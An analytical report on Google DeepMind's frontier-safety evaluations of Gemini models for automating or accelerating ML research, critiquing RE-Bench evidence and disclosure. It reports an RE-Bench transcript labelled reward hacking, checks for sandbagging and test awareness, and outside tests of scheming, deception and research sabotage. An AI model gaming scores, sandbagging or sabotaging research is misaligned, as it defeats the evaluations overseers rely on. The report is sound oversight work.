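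The promise's wording makes no exception for experimental models, and a model that anyone can use for free is plainly a public release. But it sets no deadline, so three weeks without a card broke the promise as written only if a report has to accompany the release. The 16 April card is a clearer failure because it had no dangerous capability results, and Google can hardly have thought it irresponsible to disclose them, since it published them 12 days later.

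By the same standard, Google's disclosure was worse for Gemini 2.0 than for 2.5 Pro, although critics focused on 2.5 Pro. Four months after launch, the Gemini 2.0 Flash model card still omitted these results, and Google did not publish the technical report covering both generations, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), until June.

The second set came from an AI summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), first published on 21 May 2024, has three provisions that bear on the charge:

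- Commitment I requires companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and to consider external evaluations "as appropriate".
- Commitment VII, which *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* reproduces, requires "public transparency on the implementation" of the earlier commitments. It excepts disclosures that would increase risk, or reveal sensitive commercial information, out of proportion to the benefit to society.
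- Commitment VIII requires companies to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing the risks.

*Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the activist group PauseAI, accused Google of violating the spirit of commitment I and explicitly violating commitment VIII. The second accusation is stronger. Commitment VIII only requires a company to explain whether and how it uses outside testers, so Google could have complied by saying that it used none. When Fortune asked in April whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated the model, Google did not answer. Commitment I includes the phrase "as appropriate", which leaves a company a lot of discretion, and Google maintained that it had tested the model itself before release. Commitment VII has no deadline, but publishing a risk assessment after hundreds of millions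 of people have the model defeats much of its purpose.

On 29 August 2025, PauseAI published an open letter making the same accusation. Sixty UK parliamentarians from several parties signed it, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), the signatories asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can access it, and to publish safety evaluations on a set timeline. They also asked it to name the government agencies and other outside testers involved in each release, and to say when the testing took place. They rejected Doshi's defence, arguing that calling a publicly accessible model "experimental" did not release Google from its obligations.

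Google answered that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". Google then told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, only after the release on 25 March. It also named three outside groups, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but in its account of the reply, TIME did not say whether anyone outside Google had tested the model's ability to do AI research.

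## Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think, June to August 2025

In June 2025 Google published the technical report it had promised on the Gemini 2.5 family. On 1 August it published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that uses more computation to explore several lines of reasoning in parallel. Google concluded both times that the model was below its alert threshold for ML research, though its reasons changed between May and August.

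### The technical report's findings

Google ran its full set of framework tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro because the model was markedly better than Gemini 2.0 Pro. In its results table, Google reported that the model's best RE-Bench solutions scored between 50% and 125% of "the best expert-written solutions", and it marked both critical levels for ML research as not reached. In the text, as in May, it answered "No" for Autonomy level 1 (full automation) and "Likely no" for Uplift level 1 (substantial acceleration).

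Google's reason for the "No" was that the model had not reached the alert threshold, although "the gap between Gemini and expert humans has shrunk". It also cited the narrowness of RE-Bench. Unlike in May, it said the threshold was a specific average score across all the tasks, higher than human performance, but it did not give the number.

Nor did it give the model's average in the text or the results table, so May's 0.73 remained the only published one.

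The June figures allow a rough estimate of the average score. Google wrote that the model's best solutions beat the human-written reference on two tasks. If the 50–125% range covers all five tasks, the best solution scored 1.25 on one task, more than 1 on another and 0.5 on at least one. The average of the five best solutions is then between 0.75 and 1. The score that counts towards the threshold would be somewhat lower, because many of the random samples used to calculate it don't include the best attempt. Averages of 0.73 and 0.9 are both compatible with this estimate.

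It is also unclear what the 125% is a percentage of. The results table refers to the best expert-written solutions. Under the chart, Google wrote that the model had surpassed expert human performance in two cases. That is a different standard from the task author's reference solution, which is the more likely baseline given the scoring formula under the chart.

Google charted the results for each task alongside METR's scores for human experts and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. In the text, it gave no figures for individual tasks and did not say whether the 50–125% range came from its 45-minute or two-hour attempts.

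The written findings on ML research include no score for Gemini 2.0 Pro, although for cyber attacks Google compared the 2.5 and 2.0 models at each level of difficulty. Google must have had an earlier measurement in mind when it wrote that the gap to experts had shrunk, and its closing discussion listed ML research among the critical capabilities with "notable increases". Google also reported that between Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro, scores rose from 34.2% to 67.2% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software bugs, and from 16.9% to 82.2% on Aider Polyglot, a code-editing test. By Google's account, these gains took about a year. They can't be converted into RE-Bench points, but they make it plausible that Gemini's RE-Bench scores were also rising fast.

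### A new reason for "Likely no"

In May, Google DeepMind had based its inability argument on the model's poor median score and limited it to "current capability levels". The limit was sensible because the argument works only for weak models.

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post from the AI Lab Watch newsletter, includes a figure from before the 9 May correction. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 0.15 when Google counted single attempts and about 0.72 when it allowed several. The puzzling "10-30% of human expert performance" in the May card therefore probably described a typical attempt.

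The argument that the model is unable to do the work is convincing at a score of 0.15, but the model no longer looks unable at 0.73, with some of its best attempts beating the reference solution. In June, Google stopped arguing from the median and used the alert threshold instead. Google wrote that because Gemini 2.5 Pro was below the threshold for Autonomy level 1, it "likely lacks the necessary capabilities" to automate or significantly uplift any significant part of the research process. Google acknowledged that it still had no dedicated test for the uplift level.

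Google also became a little more cautious about its safety buffer. In May it wrote that when a model is below an alert threshold, "we can assume" that models built before the next regular test will not reach the critical level. In June it wrote only that they were unlikely to reach it. Deep Think followed soon afterwards, and Google gave it a full set of tests of its own because of its "exceptional differences" from the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro models.

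### Deep Think's score of 0.96

Google DeepMind reported that Deep Think scored 87.6% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, compared with 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Deep Think scored 60.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%.

Deep Think's average normalised score on RE-Bench was 0.96, which Google described as "broadly similar" to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Deep Think did better on some tasks, particularly Restricted Architecture MLM (building a language model without division or exponentiation), and worse on others. Overall, it fell short of the alert threshold.

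"Broadly similar" is hard to reconcile with the only average that Google had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was 0.73, compared with 0.96 for Deep Think. The difference of 0.23 per task adds up to 1.15 points over five tasks, even after subtracting the tasks on which Deep Think did worse. That is more than the distance from the starting solution to the reference solution on one task.

The most likely explanation seems to be that Google compared Deep Think with a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that scored higher than the March version's 0.73, though the card doesn't confirm this. The estimate of 0.75 to 1 from the June figures is consistent with this explanation. The confidence intervals may also be so wide that Google did not consider a difference of 0.23 meaningful, or Google may have calculated the two averages differently.

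The answer matters for the safety buffer. If later versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored around 0.9, routine updates had raised the score by nearly 0.2 within months. If they stayed at 0.73, Deep Think raised it by 0.23. Another rise of either size would take the next model to about 1.1 or 1.2, and an outside reader could not tell whether that would set off an alert. Google's disclosures establish only that the August threshold was above 0.96 and, unless Google had changed it since June, above human performance.

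Google explained its "No" for the autonomy level by writing that Deep Think "still lags human performance overall". Deep Think's average score of 0.96 was only 0.04 below the reference solution's, so Google was probably comparing it with METR's experts, whose results it again showed in the chart. The only other AI model whose results Google credited to METR's study there was still Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by then more than a year old.

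If Google's "broadly similar" is right, Deep Think did only a little better at research engineering despite much better results in mathematics and programming. Google did not explain why, but one possible reason is the time limit. A model that thinks for longer before each step can try fewer changes in two hours, and Google listed "occasional slowness or timeout issues" among Deep Think's limitations. The task with the clearest gain, Restricted Architecture MLM, depends heavily on finding a workable design, and exploring several ideas in parallel should help most with that.

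Google gave each agent at least 20 attempts per task. If it again drew samples of 16, the best of 20 attempts would appear in about 56% of those samples, compared with 49% for the best of 24, so a single lucky run could affect the result slightly more than before.

### "No", "Likely no" and "CCL not reached"

By August, Google had stated its conclusions on ML research three times in four months.

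| | May card | June technical report | August card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March version | Gemini 2.5 Pro, up to the June versions | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
| RE-Bench result | Average of 0.73 | Best solutions at 50–125% of the best expert-written ones | Average of 0.96 |
| Autonomy level 1 | "No": far from human performance | "No": below the alert threshold | "No": behind humans overall, on tasks simpler than real research |
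| Uplift level 1 | "Likely no": poor median score | "Likely no": below the alert threshold for autonomy, so it "likely lacks" the ability | "Likely no": same premise, so it is "highly likely" to lack the ability |
| Results table | "CCL not reached" for both | "CCL not reached" for both | "CCL not reached" for both |

In the text, Google ruled out full automation but considered substantial acceleration only unlikely. The results tables don't show this difference in confidence between the two critical capability levels (CCLs).

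Google never said what probability it meant by "likely". A 30% chance and a 3% chance that a model has reached a critical level would both fit "Likely no", but they would call for very different precautions. Google put "CCL not reached" in the table, treating the doubt as small enough to ignore, and announced no mitigations for ML research.

Google stated its supporting argument more confidently in August than in June, although the evidence for it had weakened. In June, it wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro "likely" lacked the ability to speed up research significantly. In August, it wrote that this was "highly likely" for Deep Think, which it described as an exceptional advance and which had a higher published score. Google also left out its June admission that it had no dedicated test for uplift, without reporting that it had developed one. The stronger wording may be an accident of editing, since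 the answer was still "Likely no", but nothing in the Deep Think card justifies more confidence than in June.

### From automation to acceleration

Google had one test and two levels to judge. Its argument in August that Deep Think had not reached the uplift level was this:

1. Deep Think's average on RE-Bench is below the alert threshold for Autonomy level 1.
2. So it is highly likely that the model can neither automate nor significantly speed up a significant part of the research process.
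3. So the model has probably not reached Uplift level 1.

Statement 3 follows from statement 2, because a model that can't significantly speed up any large part of AI research can't double the pace of AI progress. But statement 2 doesn't follow from statement 1, because it also covers what people can do with the model's help, and nobody works with the model during RE-Bench.

The argument holds only if a model would cross the alert threshold for autonomy before it became useful enough to accelerate research substantially. Both should happen some way before full automation, but Google gave no reason to think that the autonomy alert would come first.

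Google's own cyber tests show that a model can reach the alert threshold for uplift without reaching the one for autonomy, at least in cybersecurity. In the June technical report, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only one of the 13 hard challenges in a suite that tests whether a model can carry out attacks by itself. It stayed below the alert threshold for cyber autonomy but reached the one for cyber uplift. Google would have missed the uplift alert if it had relied on the autonomous suite alone.

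Google DeepMind recognized this problem in the Deep Think card, where it wrote that the autonomous suite "cannot rule out" the cyber uplift level because people could get significant help with phases of an attack that the suite doesn't cover. Partly for this reason, it had built a second benchmark of 48 challenges on key skills. The same objection applies to RE-Bench, which Google acknowledged leaves out most of the work in ML research, but three pages later Google made the argument for ML research that it had rejected for cyber attacks.

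Deep Think's RE-Bench score of 0.96 was low only compared with an alert threshold that Google had set above human performance. A truly low score would still be evidence against a large speed-up.

Google's other reason for the autonomy "No" also does little to exclude uplift. Google noted that RE-Bench limits the context and preparation a task requires, which makes the tasks simpler for the model than most real research. That is a good reason to doubt that the model could run a research project alone. But a researcher working with the model can supply the missing context by choosing the problem, explaining the codebase, writing a first version and deciding how to measure success. Part of a real project then starts to resemble a RE-Bench task. The preparation might take so long that the researcher gains nothing, but Google reported no test that measured this.

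Google was already using Gemini in AI development. It wrote in the technical report that it had made a point of "leveraging the model itself" in post-training, which made quality control of the training data more efficient. For the Deep Think card, it used Gemini 2.5 Pro to speed up the review of test transcripts. These examples are modest, but they show people using a model to do parts of AI development faster, which RE-Bench can't measure. Google didn't estimate the time saved in either case and, as in May, reported no measurement of how much its own use of Gemini had sped up its research.

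The conclusion was probably still correct, because doubling the pace of AI progress is hard. A tool that makes the tasks it helps with three times as fast has to help with 75% of all research work to double the overall speed. If it makes them only twice as fast, it has to help with all of the work. Researchers who work faster also still have to wait for computing power. This argument doesn't depend on an alert threshold for autonomy, and Google could have made it directly, with evidence about which parts of its researchers' work Gemini was speeding up and by how much.

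*Gemini 2.5 Pro From 0506 to 0605*, a LessWrong post that reviewed the technical report, took a similar view. It welcomed Google's admission that it could not rule out that Gemini had reached the uplift level, but thought this unlikely. It guessed that Gemini 3.0 would reach the level, and expected Google to redefine the level to make it harder to reach as scores rose. Google did change the definition that September, in version 3.0 of its framework, but there is no evidence that rising scores were the reason.

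### Checks on the Deep Think results

Reward hacking can make a model look more capable than it is, while a broken test environment or a formatting error can make a capable model fail. When an evaluation finds that a model is below a threshold, these false failures are the greater concern.

Google DeepMind sampled transcripts of the agents' attempts in each risk domain and spot-checked for spurious failures and bugs, partly by hand and partly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also looked for reward hacking, especially on RE-Bench, where other models were known to have done it. It found no evidence of invalid experiments and reported that several strong results came from creative solutions.

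These are useful checks, but Google did not say how many transcripts it sampled or how it chose them. In May it was more specific, saying that it had looked at the best, median and lowest-scoring RE-Bench attempts. Google also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to help review Deep Think's transcripts, and because the two models are closely related, Gemini 2.5 Pro may fail to flag some of Deep Think's tricks. Manual inspection reduces this problem, but how much depends on how much of it Google did.

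Spot checks also wouldn't reveal whether a better set-up than METR's scaffold could have got a higher score from the model. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* gives an example of how much the set-up can matter: on part of RE-Bench, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had got 0.51 from the same model. An error of that size in Google's test would move a score of 0.96 far above the reference solution's. Nothing suggests that Google's test was that far off, but such errors matter more for a model so near human level than for one scoring 0.2.

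Google ran the evaluations on a preliminary implementation of Deep Think, which differed slightly from the public one in its thinking prompt and in how the servers handled long outputs. Google did not believe that these differences meaningfully affected its assessment, but it gave no comparison of the two implementations. Google's view is plausible for a small change of prompt. The handling of long outputs could matter more in a test where an agent works for hours, since an interrupted response may waste part of an attempt.

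There was also a stronger, slower version of Deep Think. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reported that the version that reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad needed hours for its problems, and that Google gave access only to a select group of mathematicians and researchers. The public version reached bronze level. The card has no separate ML research result for the stronger version. Concentrating on the public model is less reasonable in ML research than in most domains, because internal use matters too and a research team may be willing to wait hours for a better answer.

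### Testing by outside groups

Google described external testing in both documents, but reported none for ML research. For the technical report, Google paid independent groups to test the 6 May preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro over several weeks. The groups chose their own methods and did not test the final model. Google summarised their findings on autonomous systems, cyber misuse, weapons risks and harms to society.

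For the first of these, the testers examined whether the model would deceive its users or developers, whether it could scheme when scheming was an effective strategy, and whether it could sabotage other language models. They found its scheming ability similar to that of other models. These tests are relevant to whether a company can trust Gemini as a research assistant, but they did not measure how much Gemini would speed up the research.

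For Deep Think, Google DeepMind reported interim external results on weapons and cyber risks, and said that outside testing for deceptive alignment (whether a model could covertly undermine human control) was still under way. The section on ML research contains only Google's own tests. Outsiders could also have run RE-Bench, which is open source, and METR's public logs include a run of a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google did not include METR's run in its evidence, and Google alone decided whether a score of 0.96 called for a closer look.

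On biological and chemical risk, by contrast, Google had 15 internal and external experts test Deep Think in selected attack scenarios. Google found that the model had reached the alert threshold and wrote in its results table that it needed more evaluation to decide whether the model had reached the critical level. In the meantime, it released the model with extra safeguards, including misuse monitoring and the ability to disable abusive accounts.

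## Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in preview in November 2025 and added it to Search and the Gemini app the same day. Pichai wrote in the launch announcement, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, that the app had more than 650 million monthly users. That month, Google also published a model card and its first separate report on framework tests of a Gemini model, which was 25 pages long. It had published no framework results for Gemini 2.5 Pro until five weeks after that model's release.

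Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) covers ML research in one row of a table. According to that row, the model did better than Gemini 2.5 but remained "substantially below the alert threshold" and reached neither critical level. The separate report has about two pages on the subject.

### What the separate report added

For Gemini 2.5, Google defined each level and then went straight to a test result. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind also described the harms it wanted to prevent and its checks on the tests themselves, but in some respects it disclosed less than it had for Deep Think in August.

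| | Deep Think card, August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro report, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat models for ML research | None | Four |
| Average RE-Bench score | 0.96 | Not given |
| Version tested on RE-Bench | Preliminary implementation | Several versions, including the final one |
| Outside tests related to ML research | None reported | Sabotage of AI research |
| Checks for deliberate underperformance | None reported | Automated and manual |
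| Who approved the release | Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council | "Google's internal decision making processes" |
| Automation (earlier "autonomy") level reached? | "No" | "No" |
| Acceleration (earlier "uplift") level reached? | "Likely no" | "No" |

Google improved its ML research evaluation by testing the final version of Gemini 3 Pro and charting the results. For weapons and misalignment, it ran its main tests on an earlier version and argued that the final one was not materially more capable. Readers don't have to rely on that argument for ML research.

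Google used Gemini to help check transcripts for faults in the tests, as it had for Deep Think. This time it reported that the automated checks covered 12 kinds of failure, such as hallucinations, faulty tool calls and error messages from the test environment.

The most serious omission is the average score. Google charted the five task scores next to those of human experts and Gemini 2.5, but gave neither the average nor the alert threshold in the text, so readers could not verify the word "substantially".

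### Two large gains and three small changes

Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same as the Gemini 2.5 models on three of the five RE-Bench tasks and roughly twice as high on the other two, the Scaling Law Experiment and Optimize LLM Foundry.

The gain on the Scaling Law Experiment is probably more important. Google averages all attempts on this task, so a few lucky runs can't explain the doubled score, and the typical attempt must have improved a great deal. The task is also the closest of the five to ordinary research.

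METR probably scores Optimize LLM Foundry on a logarithmic scale, so doubling the score means squaring the speed-up. For example, raising the score from about 0.6 to about 1.2 would mean making the task's training script four times as fast as the original, rather than twice as fast.

Google DeepMind published Gemini 3 Pro's average human-normalised score three months later, in the next model's card. The score was 1.04, slightly above that of the human-written reference solutions. Google DeepMind says on its frontier safety page that its safety reports contain "the full results from our evaluations", but they did not include this score.

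The average makes it possible to work out roughly what happened on the individual tasks. Five tasks at an average of 1.04 add up to 5.2 points. Suppose that two scores exactly doubled and three stayed the same. The result then depends on where the Gemini 2.5 models started:

| Gemini 2.5 average | Two improved tasks, average before and after | Other three tasks, average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, May card) | 0.78 → 1.55 | 0.70 |
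| 0.96 (Deep Think, August card) | 0.20 → 0.40 | 1.47 |

The lower starting point fits the published chart better. In *Gemini 3*, a review on his blog TheZvi, Zvi Mowshowitz read the chart as showing that Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly worse than a human on the suite, while Gemini 3 Pro beat the humans on two tasks, one of them by a lot, and came close on a third. "Roughly double" is also consistent with figures in between. Still, an average of 1.04 probably describes a model that was excellent at two kinds of research engineering and well short of the reference solution on some of the rest, rather than about level with it everywhere.

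Gemini 3 Pro might have scored higher on RE-Bench with better tools. Google kept METR's 2024 scaffold with minimal changes, which makes the comparison with Gemini 2.5 fairer but makes the score a less reliable guide to what Google's own researchers could achieve with the model. For the cyber tests, Google instead gave the model a web search tool, a tool for reading long files and more steps per attempt. It accepted that this spoiled the comparison with older models because it cared more about measuring the newest one accurately. Google's security rule against internet access in RE-Bench excluded web search, but Google could still have improved the scaffold in other ways.

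Google also tested Gemini 3 Pro in Deep Think mode. The model card says only that the results were "consistent with the original Gemini 3 Pro assessment" and gives no separate RE-Bench score.

The average of 1.04 being "substantially below" the threshold implies that the threshold is well above the reference solutions' score, but it could be 1.4 or 2. Google may also have moved it since the summer, because version 3.0 of the framework redefined both ML research levels in September. The new framework did change the outcome for weapons risks. Deep Think had reached that alert threshold in August, but Google found that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it under the updated framework, which it called "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". Google did not say whether it had also recalibrated the ML research threshold.

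### Automation

Google answered "No" for Automation level 1 because the model's RE-Bench performance "continues to fall substantially below the capability required". That answer is almost certainly right, but the RE-Bench result supports it less strongly than Google's wording suggests.

On average, Gemini 3 Pro's best attempts on RE-Bench slightly beat the reference solutions. RE-Bench can show that a model can't automate AI research only if the model does badly on it, so any evidence that Gemini 3 Pro can't do so has to come from the parts of AI research that RE-Bench doesn't test.

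The cyber chapter of the same report contains better evidence for the "No". Google gave Gemini 3 Pro two sets of hacking challenges. The older set tests single bottleneck skills, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability, and the model solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges. The newer set simulates whole attacks, in which the model must scout a network, break in, look around and break in again. The model solved none of these 13 challenges from start to finish.

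RE-Bench resembles the older cyber set. If Gemini 3 Pro had the same weakness in ML research, it could do many of a team's separate tasks and still be far from doing the team's whole job, which is a long chain of such tasks. Google had built the harder cyber set because it expected the older one to become too easy for models. It reported no similarly harder set for ML research, where a model had now matched the reference solutions.

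Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate supports the same conclusion. It failed about two in three attempts in Stanford AIMS Lab's data, and a model that fails at two of every three steps can't work on its own for weeks.

The finding is less secure if "any team of researchers at Google" means that replacing one team is enough. A team that mostly speeds up training code does work much like Optimize LLM Foundry, one of the two tasks on which Gemini 3 Pro improved most. "No" is still the likely answer, because even that team has to decide which code to speed up and work in a huge codebase that others keep changing. But an average over five benchmark tasks can't show this, and a test on that team's real work would be needed.

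Google offered no evidence about the cost condition, which requires the model to do the work at roughly the same cost as people. It didn't need any, because a model that lacks the ability doesn't meet the definition, regardless of cost.

### Acceleration

Acceleration level 1 concerns a speed-up that has already happened. Google answered "No" because Gemini 3 Pro was below the warning threshold for automation and was therefore "not yet capable of substantially accelerating the rate of AI progress".

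The finding rests entirely on the claim that Gemini 3 Pro can't speed up progress. That claim can answer a question about the past, since a model that can't speed up progress hasn't done so. But Google's only stated support for it is a benchmark for a different level. Google had made the same inference for Deep Think, and the inference is hard to reconcile with several of Google's own statements.

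One of them is its reason for having two levels, which is that either capability alone could raise some of the risks. If no model below the automation warning line could accelerate research substantially, watching only for automation would carry little risk of missing acceleration.

In version 3.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind expected acceleration to stem from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". It therefore recommended a lower level of security for acceleration than for automation, because a thief who stole only the model would get only part of what speeds up the research. RE-Bench tests the model in a general-purpose scaffold, with no researcher and none of Google's internal tools, so it leaves out what Google expected to be the main source of acceleration.

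Although Google also wrote that its updated risk assessment looks more directly at real-world harm, "rather than primarily focusing on model capability in isolation", it still looked at capability in isolation for ML research.

Google considers meaningful acceleration unlikely only "so long as performance on this benchmark remains low". A score of 1.04 is low compared with Google's undisclosed threshold, but not compared with the reference solutions. The November report did not include the score, so readers could not judge for themselves whether it was low.

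### What direct evidence would look like

Three kinds of evidence would bear on the acceleration level more directly than RE-Bench does.

- The pace of progress. Google could track how much computing power it needs to train a model to a fixed level of performance. If that amount used to fall to a third each year and now falls to a fifth, better methods are arriving faster. This measures the speed-up itself, but it doesn't reveal the cause, which might be Gemini, more staff or more chips for experiments.
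- Controlled trials. Google could take a few hundred real research tasks, let its researchers use Gemini on a random half of them and compare the times. This isolates Gemini's contribution, though only for tasks short enough to finish during the trial.
- Records of use. Google could report which parts of their work its researchers give to Gemini, and how much of the output they keep. Such records can't show how long the work would have taken without it, but they do show how far the results of a trial apply.

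Google could combine trials and usage records to estimate the speedup. Suppose a trial finds that Gemini cuts the time for a task by 30%, and records show that researchers use it for half of their work. Their total working time would then fall by 15%, so they would work about 1.18 times as fast. AI progress would probably speed up by less, because experiments would still have to wait for chips. Numbers like these would support a "No" much better than a benchmark average does. Higher numbers would give Google an early warning.

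Google's report does not compare ML researchers who had AI help with those who did not, although it includes similar comparisons in other domains. To measure harmful manipulation, Google recruited 610 people and compared those who talked to a chatbot with those who read flashcards. For biological risk, it considered early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, an outside group, which tested whether language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped novices with laboratory work more than the internet alone did. The same design would work with AI researchers, many of whom Google employs.

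The report does show in passing that Google was using AI to develop AI. Staff used Gemini to go through test transcripts faster. One stage of Gemini 3 Pro's training used examples of written-out reasoning, which Google generated with other reasoning models instead of having people write them. Google gave no estimate of the time saved in either case. Its launch announcement promoted Gemini 3 as "boosting developer productivity", which is relevant because AI researchers spend much of their time writing code. This marketing claim is weak evidence of a large effect, but it makes the lack of a measurement harder to excuse.

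Google could not have measured Gemini 3 Pro's own effect in November 2025, because the model was new and progress over a year can't reflect a tool that researchers have had for a few weeks. But Google had been using Gemini 2.5 models since at least March. If those models had made its researchers only slightly faster, and Gemini 3 Pro was a moderate improvement on them, a substantial acceleration would have been unlikely. Google could have made that argument, and its framework expressly allows it to use information about its own progress. If it did so internally, it left this out of the report.

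The finding is still plausible. Speeding up all of AI progress is much harder than speeding up some of the coding, and a model that fails most attempts at two-hour tasks is unlikely to have sped up AI progress as a whole. But this argument rests on general considerations, so it supports "probably not" better than "No".

### From "Likely no" to "No"

In August, Google answered "Likely no" on acceleration in Google DeepMind's Deep Think card. It dropped the "likely" in November, although the published average had risen from 0.96 to 1.04 on essentially the same test.

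The new definition could explain the change, but Google defended its answer differently. Since version 3.0 of the framework, the definition has required the speed-up to have already happened. Nobody has had time to speed up much with a model on its release day, so a firm "No" is easy to defend. Google instead wrote that the model was not *capable* of substantial acceleration, the claim it had hedged three months earlier.

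Google's procedure may also have made a hedged answer harder to give. Google applies mitigations if it cannot rule out that a model has reached a level. "Likely no" fits awkwardly with this rule because it suggests that some doubt remains. By answering "No", Google claimed to have ruled the level out with a margin for the limits of its tests. This claim is stronger than the one it made about Deep Think, but the published evidence for it is no better.

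Because the answer was "No", Google's framework did not require a safety case or the stronger security attached to this level. Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical levels for cyber attacks or weapons development either. Google still launched it with extra safeguards against both as a precaution, but announced none for ML research.

Google also relied on the assessment for other models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* refers to the evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro in its frontier safety section.

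### Sabotage tests and checks for sandbagging

Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier Gemini models, but unlikely to be able to cause a catastrophe that way on its own during internal use. Google's experts agreed.

This was the first outside testing that Google reported under the heading of ML research. It addressed one of the four threat models, the danger of depending on an untrustworthy assistant, but didn't measure whether Gemini makes research faster. The testers used an earlier version of the model, which Google considered similar to the final one.

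Google did not name the testers in the report. In the launch announcement, Demis Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief executive and chief technology officer, said that the UK's AI Security Institute had early access and that Apollo, Vaultis, Dreadnode "and more" provided independent assessments. Google DeepMind (2025) named the same three companies in a post on 11 December. Google did not specify in either announcement which group ran which test, so outsiders can't tell who reached the conclusion about sabotage or ask them how they reached it. Giving the institute early access was still an improvement on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google shared with the institute only after release.

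Google also looked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly because it detects that it is being tested. A model that did this on RE-Bench could score below the alert threshold even if its real ability were above it. Google ran automated checks in every domain and had people read transcripts for ML research and misalignment. In some transcripts, Gemini 3 Pro showed awareness of being in an artificial environment, but Google found no examples of sandbagging.

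An appendix to the report quotes some of these transcripts and labels the one from RE-Bench "Reward hacking". With time running out, the model planned to have its solution scored once more in case it got "a lucky low validation loss", meaning a good result by chance. This mild trick would raise the score, so it doesn't weaken a finding that the model is below the threshold. Google did not say how common this behavior was.

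Checks like these depend on the model's written reasoning accurately reflecting why it acts as it does. Using automated measures, Google rated 99.98% of transcripts as comprehensible and 99.85% as informative about the model's output. It also said that, apart from a length penalty and minor exceptions, it had not rewarded the model for what its reasoning looked like, which reduces one incentive to write misleading reasoning. Zvi pointed out that comprehensible reasoning is not necessarily faithful, and a model that hid its motives well could pass both measures.

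### Responses to the report

Zvi called ML research the most important part of the assessment and accepted Google's conclusion, writing "I buy this" and adding that Gemini 3 did not seem especially close to causing real trouble. He based this on the chart and his general impression of the model. He did not discuss the step from the automation threshold to the acceleration level, so his agreement gives some support to the conclusion but not to Google's argument for it.

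He made the model look more impressive than the test does in one respect, by noting that Gemini 3 had two hours to match what a human did in eight. Two hours is the limit for a single attempt, but the scores on four of the five tasks come from the best of 16 attempts, with a combined limit of 32 hours.

He also thought the sabotage conclusion was correct but found it "odd" that Google had turned to outsiders here. He thought a company should check everything itself and then add outside tests in key places. Google also reported outside tests in its other domains. The choice of subject was odder, because the testers examined whether Gemini would damage AI research, while Google reported no outside test of how much Gemini could contribute to it.

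Zvi was much more critical of the evidence Google showed. He called the report "highly frustrating to read" because it repeatedly withheld key information or made it hard to understand, and he complained about the lack of third-party reports. His main examples came from domains other than ML research. Google had published ratios for how much more persuasive the model was than flashcards, without the underlying success rates, and had dismissed a cyber alert based on a new test without showing the test's details. He might have made the same complaint about ML research, where Google reported how the model compared with a threshold without giving the score or the threshold.

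He did credit Google for treating manipulation as a severe risk when other major laboratories did not, though he disliked how Google tested it. He saw no frontier safety problem with Gemini 3 and did not think releasing it was a mistake. A reader commenting on his review was glad that Google had published the safety results with the model, instead of a month later as with Gemini 2.5. The same reader asked why Google had not named its outside testers, who could at least have confirmed the basic facts.

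Other prominent criticism concerned the model's behaviour, not the ML research finding. Zvi quoted Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US research organisation, who reported that Gemini did worse than GPT, Claude and Grok on measures such as jailbreaks, deception and harmful actions as an agent. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* similarly ranked Gemini 3 Pro as the strongest system on nearly all general capability benchmarks but behind its rivals on safety. If the ranking is right, it matters most for the threat model about untrustworthy assistants, because a laboratory has more reason to give research work to a very capable model, and deception by such a model could do the laboratory more harm.

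## Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon, 2026

Google introduced Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 as the successor to Gemini 3 Pro. According to its model card, the new model averaged 1.27 on RE-Bench, up from Gemini 3 Pro's 1.04. Google DeepMind concluded in the card that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached neither critical capability level (CCL) for ML research, and wrote that its average performance "remains beneath the alert threshold for the CCLs".

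This time Google published the score straight away, but without a confidence interval, the number of attempts or the human experts' scores. It referred readers to the November report on Gemini 3 Pro for details. Google DeepMind's frontier safety page still listed only that report some time after April 2026, so Google apparently did not publish one for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Google singled out one task, speeding up a training script, on which Gemini's solution ran twice as fast as the human reference. That task alone doesn't explain the high average. The other four tasks averaged 1.09 if Google's score of 2 for this task is right, or 1.19 if the score was really about 1.6.

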